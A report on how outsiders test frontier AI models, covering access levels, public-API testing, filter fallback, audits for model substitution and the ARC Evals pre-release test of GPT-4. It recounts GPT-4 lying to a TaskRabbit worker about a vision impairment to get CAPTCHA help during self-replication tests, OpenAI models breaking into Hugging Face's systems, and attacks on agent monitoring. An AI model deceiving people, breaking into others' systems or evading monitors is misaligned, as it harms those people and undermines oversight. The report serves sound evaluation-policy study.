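# Who Gets to Test Frontier AI Models: Public APIs, Pre-release Access and Developers' Incentives

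## What outside evaluators test and what access means

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, usually a large language model, at or near the limit of what such systems can currently do. Its developer is the company that trains it and controls access to it. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An outside evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer's staff that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so anyone can download and test the model without asking. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the weights stay on servers the developer controls and everyone else uses the model by sending requests to those servers.

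Evaluators can test a closed model in two main ways, through the public API or through pre-release access. The public API is the paid interface that any customer's software can use to send requests to a released model. Testers need no special permission to use it, but they see only the model as sold, with its safeguards in place, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop it from giving harmful help. Developers grant pre-release access before they offer a model to customers. This can let testers see much more than the public API does, but the developer sets the terms.

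### Who the evaluators are

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put the number of organisations in the field at a few dozen worldwide.

Several of the best-known outside evaluators are specialised nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how far an AI system can carry out substantial tasks on its own. SecureBio tests abilities in biology that could help someone make a weapon, and Redwood Research studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It had been a charity-backed research group, but in January Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission, and setting up a separate team to build products for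 monitoring AI agents. Commercial firms also work in this field. Irregular runs cybersecurity tests, EquiStamp builds evaluations for clients, and the consulting firm Accenture joined them in September 2026 through a partnership with Anthropic.

Governments also test frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore (NAAIMES, 2026).

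Joining that network does not give an institute the ability to run tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya contributed annotation and later task design, but had no documented model runs of its own. Under the paper's fairly demanding standard for independence, evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and report without undue influence, run and repeat their tests, and keep doing so over time.

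University researchers often have only the public API. Adan and colleagues note that people who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, which has prompted calls for a legal "safe harbour". Benchmark makers, who include academics and companies, write a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run many models on it and publish the scores. US lawmakers are drafting rules for a newer kind of body, the independent verification organisation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a licensed, expert-led body that checks whether an AI system meets specific criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness.

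### What they test

Most outside work on dangerous models begins by testing capability, such as whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack by itself. The evaluator sets tasks, records what the model does and scores it. The score depends heavily on elicitation (the work of getting a model to show its full ability) and on the harness (the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and limits). A poor harness produces a low score from a capable model, so a failed task is weaker evidence about the model's ability than a completed one.

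Some capability tests involve people working with the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an exercise for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in which biology experts worked through their own scenarios with the model and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. They used a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, because they could not have assessed the model's knowledge from a refusal.

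To test safeguards, an evaluator leaves the product's protections on and tries to get past them, for instance with a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat refusals) or a prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model will read).

Evaluators also study the model's own conduct: whether it deceives or flatters its users, sabotages work, or games the scoring of a task without doing the task. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is most harmful to these tests because good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Testers have some chance of spotting this awareness if they can read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, but customers often get only a summary of that text, or none. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is strong evidence that current systems do not game tasks to serve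 a longer-term goal, but that it is very hard to make results informative about settings other than the ones tested.

Lastly, outsiders can examine the developer as well as the model, for example by checking how a company monitors the AI agents its own staff use or by reviewing its test methods. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model with published weights, it ran costly experiments to see how dangerous a bad actor could make it through further training. It asked outside reviewers to criticise the method over several weeks, but not to repeat the experiments. OpenAI says it recorded which suggestions it adopted and explained why it declined the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls this sort of review "confirmation" and distinguishes it from "robustness" work, in which outsiders test a safety claim with their own methods. Confirmation is cheaper, but the developer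 chooses the question being studied.

UK AISI describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. It considers the science too young for any of these tests to certify that a system is safe.

### The parts of access

An evaluator's "access" to a model can mean many things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The right to publish also belongs on this list.

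An evaluator's findings depend first on which version of the model it receives. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from various points in training, and an early checkpoint may differ a good deal from the product. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, and also for one without safety filters or safety training. Testing the first shows what the public can extract from the model, while testing the second shows what would be at stake if the safeguards failed.

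Access also varies in depth. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities (how likely the model was to produce each piece of text), or lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own data). White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a request) and its gradients (how its output would shift if the weights changed).

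Testers with deeper access can measure rare behavior with fewer requests. Suppose a model gives a dangerous short answer with probability *p* = 0.005 each time someone asks. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A black-box tester who asks 100 times has about a 39% chance of seeing it, and needs roughly 600 tries to reach 95%. A tester with log-probabilities can estimate the 0.5% from far fewer requests. The gap between the two testers widens if the developer also caps the number of requests.

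Charnock and colleagues divide the information that comes with the model into four groups: training data, the developer's deployment plans, its internal test results, and its safeguards. Even a small disclosure can help a lot. For example, a tester who knows the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can more easily tell whether the model is unable to answer or has been instructed not to. The least informative form of disclosure is a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but did not provide those results.

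Practice falls furthest short on testing time. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, cut the scope of its assessment to fit, and got four. Testers can also have less usable time than they are formally given. They told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they often share a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap.

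The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require testers to get its written approval before publishing, and they class the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. SecureBio claims more freedom to publish. Developers may flag confidential business information for removal, but they may not redact a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, that sets minimum conditions for technical access, computing power, time and the evaluator's freedom over methods and write-up. If the evaluator doesn't publish a separate report, the public usually depends on the system card, the developer's own account of a model's abilities, risks and tests at release.

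### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three levels, which they match to the Code of Practice's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
| What evaluators can do | Query checkpoints and helpful-only versions; read the chain of thought; switch filters on and off | Fine-tune on their own data; change how the model selects words; see log-probabilities and filter responses | Read and alter activations; use gradients; fine-tune towards an objective of their own; test the filters separately |
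| What the developer tells them | System prompt; topics in and out of the training data; assertions about internal tests; how the safeguards work | Run-time settings; tool configurations; detailed methods of internal tests | Make-up of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
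| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, where the release decision depends on the result |

AL1 exposes little of the developer's technology and should catch obvious vulnerabilities. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). AL2 allows firmer statistics and a better estimate of the worst a model could do, since fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. It also leaks some information. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from log-probabilities alone, and a tester's record of successful bypasses would be useful to an attacker. At AL3, evaluators can find behaviour that input-output testing misses entirely, but in the worst case someone could reconstruct parts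 of the model. Developers can probably contain much of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. Longer tests also take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

They judge AL2 to be "clearly within reach" for developers today. That seems plausible, since developers have already granted most of its elements separately. The evidence for AL3 is weaker because the studies that favour white-box methods used models with published weights, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted such methods on a closed model.

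The scheme is weakest in its treatment of time. The paper describes AL1 as leaving too little time to design or rerun tests, yet its tables give AL1 the same minimum window as AL2. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Astra had less time than that minimum, so they did not reach even the lowest level. The paper acknowledges that it relies on public information, so real arrangements may differ, and that the Code is open to interpretation. The labels are also used inconsistently. Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels but place the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2 rather than AL1, as in the original, so anyone claiming "AL1 access" needs to say what it includes.

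### From training to sale

A developer might begin training a model in January, save checkpoints through the spring and start selling the model in September. Until recently, almost no outsiders would have seen the model in the spring. Embedded evaluators are the exception. They are outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. In a November 2026 post, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research describes six evaluators working with OpenAI for four months across training, testing and internal use.

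By June the developer's own engineers are using the model for their work, and an embedded evaluator can examine how the company supervises it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such exercise to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even on site, the investigators could not query the model involved.

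In August, the specialist nonprofits and firms test a near-final checkpoint, and the government institutes may too. Most outside testing to date has happened at this stage, through an API. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Some benchmark makers also receive the model shortly before launch so that their scores can appear with it. On launch day, the developer publishes its system card, and academics and everyone else can start testing through the public API. After the developer ships an update, customers may no longer be using the version that was tested.

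Some evaluators think August is too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that a misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does embedded work itself, but the break-in did happen during OpenAI's own internal testing.

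### Who decides

Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. The developer therefore usually decides whether anyone tests its model, who does it and when, and it profits from a good result. This can matter even if nobody falsifies anything. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios, and METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to yield meaningful results, which leaves that judgement with the developer. Developers do have reasons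 to invite scrutiny. They would rather learn of a dangerous flaw before their customers do, and a company with a safe model gains from having others confirm it, particularly if buyers take silence as a bad sign. Those reasons are probably weakest when a launch date is fixed and a rival is close behind, and most outside testing takes place in the weeks before a launch.

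## Testing through the public API

An outside evaluator who uses the public API avoids most of the developer's control over testing. Suppose a university group wants to know how well a newly released model solves chemistry problems. The group opens an account, enters a credit card number and receives a key that lets its software send requests. A short script sends the model 100 problems, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The script saves the replies and checks them against the correct answers.

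The group has not asked permission or signed a confidentiality agreement, and the developer has no right to review the write-up. The same script works, with small changes, on any other released model. If the group publishes its problems, settings and raw replies, a sceptic can repeat the test for the price of the requests.

The group is also testing the system that people use. Partly for this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many serious flaws found by testing released models, including weaknesses in languages with little training data and ways to remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it through the developer's API.

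### Refusals, filters and fallback

Suppose the model can solve 70 of the 100 problems, but the developer's filters block 40 percent of them at random, whether or not the model can solve them. On average, 42 of the 70 solvable problems get through, so the group records a score of 42. If the group can tell a blocked request from a wrong answer, it can correct for this by counting only the 60 problems that reached the model, which gives 42 out of 60, or 70 percent.

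Real filters select by subject, so correcting the score by leaving out blocked replies can fail. Suppose the 40 blocked problems are hard ones, and the model could have solved only 20 of them. If it solves 50 of the remaining 60, the corrected score is 83 percent, but the score without the filter would have been 70 percent. The group also may not know which replies to leave out. Longpre and colleagues point out that outsiders have difficulty telling whether a filter caught the request, the model declined, or the interface cut the answer short.

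Evaluators ran into this problem in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's filters screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. When they flagged a prompt, the API returned a refusal unless the customer had switched on a "fallback", which sent the prompt to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A score "with fallback" therefore belongs to a mixture of two models:

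score = (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *b*

Here *f* is the share of tasks that the filters flag, *a* is the main model's accuracy on the tasks it answers, and *b* is the substitute's accuracy on the flagged tasks. In the example with random filters, a substitute that solves half of the blocked tasks raises the score from 42 to 62. The same model can score 42, 62 or 70, depending on how the evaluator handles the blocked tasks.

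Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, published Fable 5's scores both with fallback to Opus 4.8 and with refusals counted as failures. Fable 5's score on the overall index barely changed, from 75.14 percent with fallback to 74.92 percent without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied the correct answer credited to Fable 5 on about 38 of every 100 questions.

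Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines benchmark scores into an index, tested Fable 5 before release with Anthropic's cooperation and included Opus 4.8's fallback answers in the scores it reported. About 8 percent of the tasks in the index went to Opus 4.8. The share was 9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult question set, but only 2 percent on the company's test of real-world work tasks. Fable 5 scored 53 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, and Opus 4.8 on its own scored a little under 46. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the flagged questions as on the rest, it supplied roughly 4 of those 53 points. Fable 5 would then still have led with every refusal counted as a failure. Fallback therefore probably makes little difference to the overall index, but it makes a large difference in the subjects that the filters target.

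Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, with Anthropic's "default" fallback, in which Anthropic's servers pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5. These substitutes produced about 4 percent of the output tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The June figure counted tasks instead of tokens, so the two figures are not evidence that Anthropic loosened its filters. A comparison page from Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1 53 points, with the label "Default Fallback", and Opus 5 51 points, without that label. Customers receive the same mixture of models, so Fable 5.1's score is a fair guide to what they are buying, but it probably slightly understates the underlying model's performance because the substitutes are weaker.

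Anthropic seems to have since made the filters easier to see. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy citing press coverage, writes that Anthropic called its original design the "wrong tradeoff" and began returning a reason with each API refusal. That would at least let testers count the refusals.

Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and Fable 5's replies for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on those terms. A benchmark loses its value if a developer trains on its questions, and customers can't check whether the developer has done so.

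### Summaries and the identity of the model

If the API returns only a summary of the chain of thought, the group cannot compare the summary with the original. A correct answer to a chemistry problem might come from sound reasoning, a lucky guess or a memory of the published solution, and the summary may not show which. It may also leave out signs of evaluation awareness. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses this situation and tries to determine from the summaries alone whether a service is running the model it advertises.

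API customers take it on trust that the provider runs the model they name in a request. A provider can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely. It may also update its software, change the system prompt or patch a weakness without telling anyone.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a statistical test. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so they could run the genuine model themselves and compare its replies with those from commercial APIs. They sent both the same 25 prompts, collected several replies to each, and calculated a distance:

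*D* = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two replies from the genuine model to the same prompt, *q* and *q*′ are two replies from the API, *k* is the number of positions where two replies have the same token, and E is the average. If replies from different sources resemble each other as much as replies from the same source do, *D* is zero. To see how large *D* gets by chance, the researchers calculated it for many pairs of batches that both came from the genuine model. They flagged an API if its *D* was larger than nearly all of these values.

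Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models that they had deliberately quantized or otherwise altered. With ten replies per prompt, it had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting the change. In the summer of 2024 they audited 31 endpoints from nine companies, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. Eleven failed, meaning that their output differed from that of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test does not identify the cause of a difference, which could be a cost-saving change or a software bug. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

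A provider that wanted to avoid detection could defeat this test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed replies from a quantized model with genuine ones. When a fifth of the replies came from the quantized model, the test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, does better on mixtures. Its method scores how surprising each reply would be if the named model had written it, adjusts the whole batch for the provider's likely settings, and counts the replies that are still unusually surprising. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16. When a tenth of the replies came from a substitute, the method had at least a 69 percent chance of catching it in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate stayed at or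 below 6.9 percent for all 26 honest endpoints. It missed the substitution entirely in one setting. The substitute there was the previous release of the same model, which is a natural choice for a provider, and it was served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings.

These checks need the weights of the named model, which outsiders do not have for GPT or Claude. With a closed model, a tester can only compare the API's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this by sending the single letter "x" every hour and recording the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. These values vary between requests even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compare averages. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and a year of hourly checks costs about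 $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them on models with published weights.

That doesn't show that closed models are more stable, because the method works only where an API returns log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that OpenAI's API returned them in March 2025 but Anthropic's did not. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need log-probabilities and reports a trial on 131 endpoints. The method finds prompts for which even tiny changes to a model sharply alter its output. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a similar monitoring service and finds large differences in stability between providers of the same named model. A tester who detects a change still has to rerun the original test to learn whether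 the change affects the result.

Some researchers cannot buy access from the developer, because it is too expensive or not sold in their country, so they use unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of these "shadow APIs" in use across 187 academic papers. They checked 24 endpoints from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model from patterns in its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through the official API and about 37 percent through the resellers. Some endpoints looked safer than the official model and others more harmful, so a safety study that relied on them could understate or overstate the official model's risks.

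Even on the official API, a test can be repeated only while the developer keeps serving the same system. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six developers and found that most were not open enough about which versions, filters and other components were running. The university group can record the date, model name and settings of its test, but it can't make the developer keep that version available. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch, and during that time no customer could repeat a test on it.

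### Cost, rate limits and timing

Small tests are cheap but imprecise. With 100 problems and a true success rate of 70 percent, chance can move the score by about 9 points in either direction (a 95 percent interval). Halving that margin takes four times as many problems, at four times the cost.

Large tests of the newest models are expensive. Running Humanity's Last Exam once on Fable 5 costs about $2,200, according to Artificial Analysis, so five runs, enough for a rough idea of how much the score varies, would cost about $11,000. The Decoder reports that requests that go to the substitute model are still billed. Developers also limit how many requests an account can send in a given time, and Cai and colleagues note that these limits, along with budgets, usually keep auditors from repeating their evaluations many times.

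Customers cannot start any of this work until launch day. If the university group finds after ten days that a model gives dangerous help, other customers will already have had access to it for ten days.

### What black-box tests can establish

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that even a patient, well-funded tester would learn too little from inputs and outputs. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, and black-box auditors can't study the parts of a system separately. A harmless reply might come from a model that has learned to refuse, or from a filter in front of a model that would have answered. The difference matters because an attacker who gets past the filter faces only the model. A developer that knows the test questions can also change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying flaw, and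 a model can pass a simple statistical check for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased.

Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have white-box access and "outside-the-box" access to the developer's data, methods and internal test results. Auditors could then trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

Developers have disputed this. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. They have some stake in the question, since three of them worked at Apollo Research, which does this kind of evaluation. But their basic point is hard to dispute, because someone with full access can run every black-box test and many others.

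Testers can also learn a little more through the public API than the term "black-box" suggests. Harrington and Vermeulen found that many developers let customers fine-tune models through the API, and some return log-probabilities. Customers usually cannot access the base model (the version before safety training) or test the filters separately.

Black-box tests can still be conclusive when the model succeeds. If it writes a working cyberattack for an ordinary customer, the product can write one, whatever the internal evidence shows. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also want deeper access, but they list two useful tests that need only inputs and outputs. One probes the model's guardrails with hostile prompts, and the other checks whether its performance holds up on unfamiliar kinds of data.

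Outsiders can also estimate an upper limit on how often the product gives harmful replies. If 300 randomly chosen prompts of some ordinary type produce none, the true rate for prompts of that type is probably below 1 percent, since at exactly 1 percent the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. This test provides little evidence about how the product responds to prompts an attacker has chosen carefully.

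### Terms of service and the safe-harbour proposal

Customers can use a public API without an invitation, but they must accept terms of service that may forbid the test itself. When Longpre and colleagues reviewed these terms in 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and other attempts to get past safeguards. Developers could close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

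Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They note that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system reproduced copyrighted images. It gave no refunds to suspended users, whose losses could soon reach hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues also describe researchers who delayed their work, chose safer topics or shared results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem was. It also leaves out people who were too worried to begin their research.

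Developers have good reasons for some of these rules. A request for help making a nerve agent looks the same whether a researcher or a poisoner sends it, and if researchers were exempt, attackers would claim to be researchers. Developers also want to stop competitors from copying a model by training their own on its answers (distillation). Fable 5's filters covered distillation too. Other restrictions are harder to defend on safety grounds. Longpre and colleagues report that Midjourney added threats of suspension and legal action that would deter copyright research.

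Several developers run researcher access programmes, which offer free or cheaper API use and sometimes deeper access. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers act as gatekeepers, so they can favour research that suits their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Longpre and colleagues add that some applicants never hear back, and that researchers have a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps. They note that this may be partly due to a backlog of applications and too few staff.

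They propose that developers make two commitments instead. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith. In the United States, a developer might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of copyright law that prohibits bypassing technical protections. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore any account it wrongly suspended.

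In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. The company would not have the sole say over who had acted in good faith. Universities, nonprofits or a public body could vet researchers and give them API keys, and would be responsible for any misuse of those keys.

Attackers could try to use the safe harbour as cover. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a person's conduct, judged afterwards, so anyone who broke the rules or the law would lose it. This works well for the legal promise but less well for the technical one, since an attacker may already have the dangerous answer by the time anyone reviews the account. Vetting in advance is therefore more important for the technical promise. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by widening its own safe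 harbour to include academic research on model safety, although what this covered remained somewhat unclear.

The proposal would not protect researchers from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out. It also would not require developers to turn off their filters. A researcher with both protections could test Fable 5 on biology without fear of losing the account, but would still get refusals.

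### Models the public cannot buy

Some models never reach the public API, so ordinary customers cannot test them. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.1 only to customers it has approved, and even the UK's AI Security Institute has lost access to it.

Tests of a public model sometimes give indirect evidence about a restricted one. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic also kept off general sale, had the same underlying model as Fable 5, so public tests of Fable 5 gave some idea of how well Mythos 5 could write software or do office work. They revealed almost nothing about the subjects that had led Anthropic to add the filters. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5, by contrast, answers biology and chemistry questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those areas.

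The public is therefore least able to test a model in the areas where its developer thinks it most dangerous. Developers have a sound reason for this, since the filters and sales restrictions that hinder testers also hinder attackers. But everyone else has to rely on measurements of these abilities by the developer or by outsiders it chooses to give access.

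## GPT-4 in 2023: an early pre-release test by outsiders, and the gap that followed

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released it in March 2023. Before the release, it let ARC Evals, a small nonprofit team led by Beth Barnes, test whether the model could operate without a person directing it. ARC Evals was a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and later renamed itself METR.

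ARC Evals was looking for what it called autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. ARC Evals argued on its website that it would be difficult to put an upper limit on the damage if such a system could also resist attempts to shut it down.

### How ARC Evals tested GPT-4

GPT-4 responds with text, so ARC Evals needed a program that turned the text into actions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes a simple loop that let the model run code, reason step by step in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers investigated whether, with a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language model API, this program could make more money, copy itself and become more robust.

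They also set narrower tasks. The model had to carry out a phishing attack on a particular person, install an open-source language model on a new server, make sensible plans, hide its traces and hire people for small jobs. ARC Evals usually simulated the result of any step that could do real harm. If the model sent an email, for example, a researcher intercepted it and replied in the target's place. When the model got stuck, the team made small changes to the prompts to see whether it could then succeed.

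In the best-known test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half-jokingly, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution. ARC Evals later wrote that the episode had received more attention than it expected. The deception got the model past one of the many obstacles it would have faced in keeping itself running on a server.

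ARC Evals found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at autonomous replication. In its summary of the results, OpenAI called the work a "preliminary model evaluation" and concluded that GPT-4 probably could not yet replicate by itself.

### What ARC Evals did not get

OpenAI gave ARC Evals several early versions of GPT-4, but not the version it released, and did not let the team fine-tune any of them. The system card states that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge that model.

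The final version had a longer context length, so it could take in more text at once, and in some cases it was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in both areas had held the earlier versions back. Fine-tuning could also have changed the result, and anyone who stole the weights could have fine-tuned the model.

The team tested the released version later in 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks, from finding information in a file to fine-tuning another language model. The released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version. The early tests had therefore understated what the product could do, although OpenAI had not aimed its additional training at such tasks.

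Even so, the agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, one agent researched someone else with the same name as the target, made an unconvincing login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web host's site. ARC Evals thought it unlikely that casual users could build a dangerous autonomous agent from either model without being able to fine-tune it. It did not claim to have found the limit of the models' abilities, since better harnesses and prompts might have improved their performance.

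OpenAI shared GPT-4's base model with some researchers. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that the base model scored 3 to 5 percent higher than the released model in its tests. However, access to a base model does not necessarily include permission to fine-tune it. OpenAI also reported that its expert testers had found the base model difficult to use effectively.

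Anthropic also gave ARC Evals access to its models in the first half of 2023, but much less is public about those tests. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on his blog AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2024) says the model was Claude 2. The list of METR's evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives only "GPT-4 and Claude", dated 17 March 2023. The Claude agent in Kinniment and colleagues' paper used an earlier model, Claude 1.3, so its results are not results for Claude 2.

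### Informal pilots, not audits

METR later wrote on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. Many readers had taken these tests for something more formal.

METR gave several reasons. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected the results to inform the decision to release a model. METR also said that it had lacked the access to do a proper evaluation, and quoted OpenAI's statement that the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. If ARC Evals had found something alarming, the public would have depended on the developer to disclose it.

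The companies had presented the work in stronger terms, which easily explains the misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) calls it an "audit" and describes audits as independent assessments of risk that go deeper than ordinary evaluations. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, a statement to the UK government, cites ARC's evaluation of Anthropic's systems as an example of third-party testing the company had taken part in. OpenAI's system card was more open about the limits, but someone who read only its summary would have learned that an outside body had examined GPT-4 and found it probably incapable of replicating.

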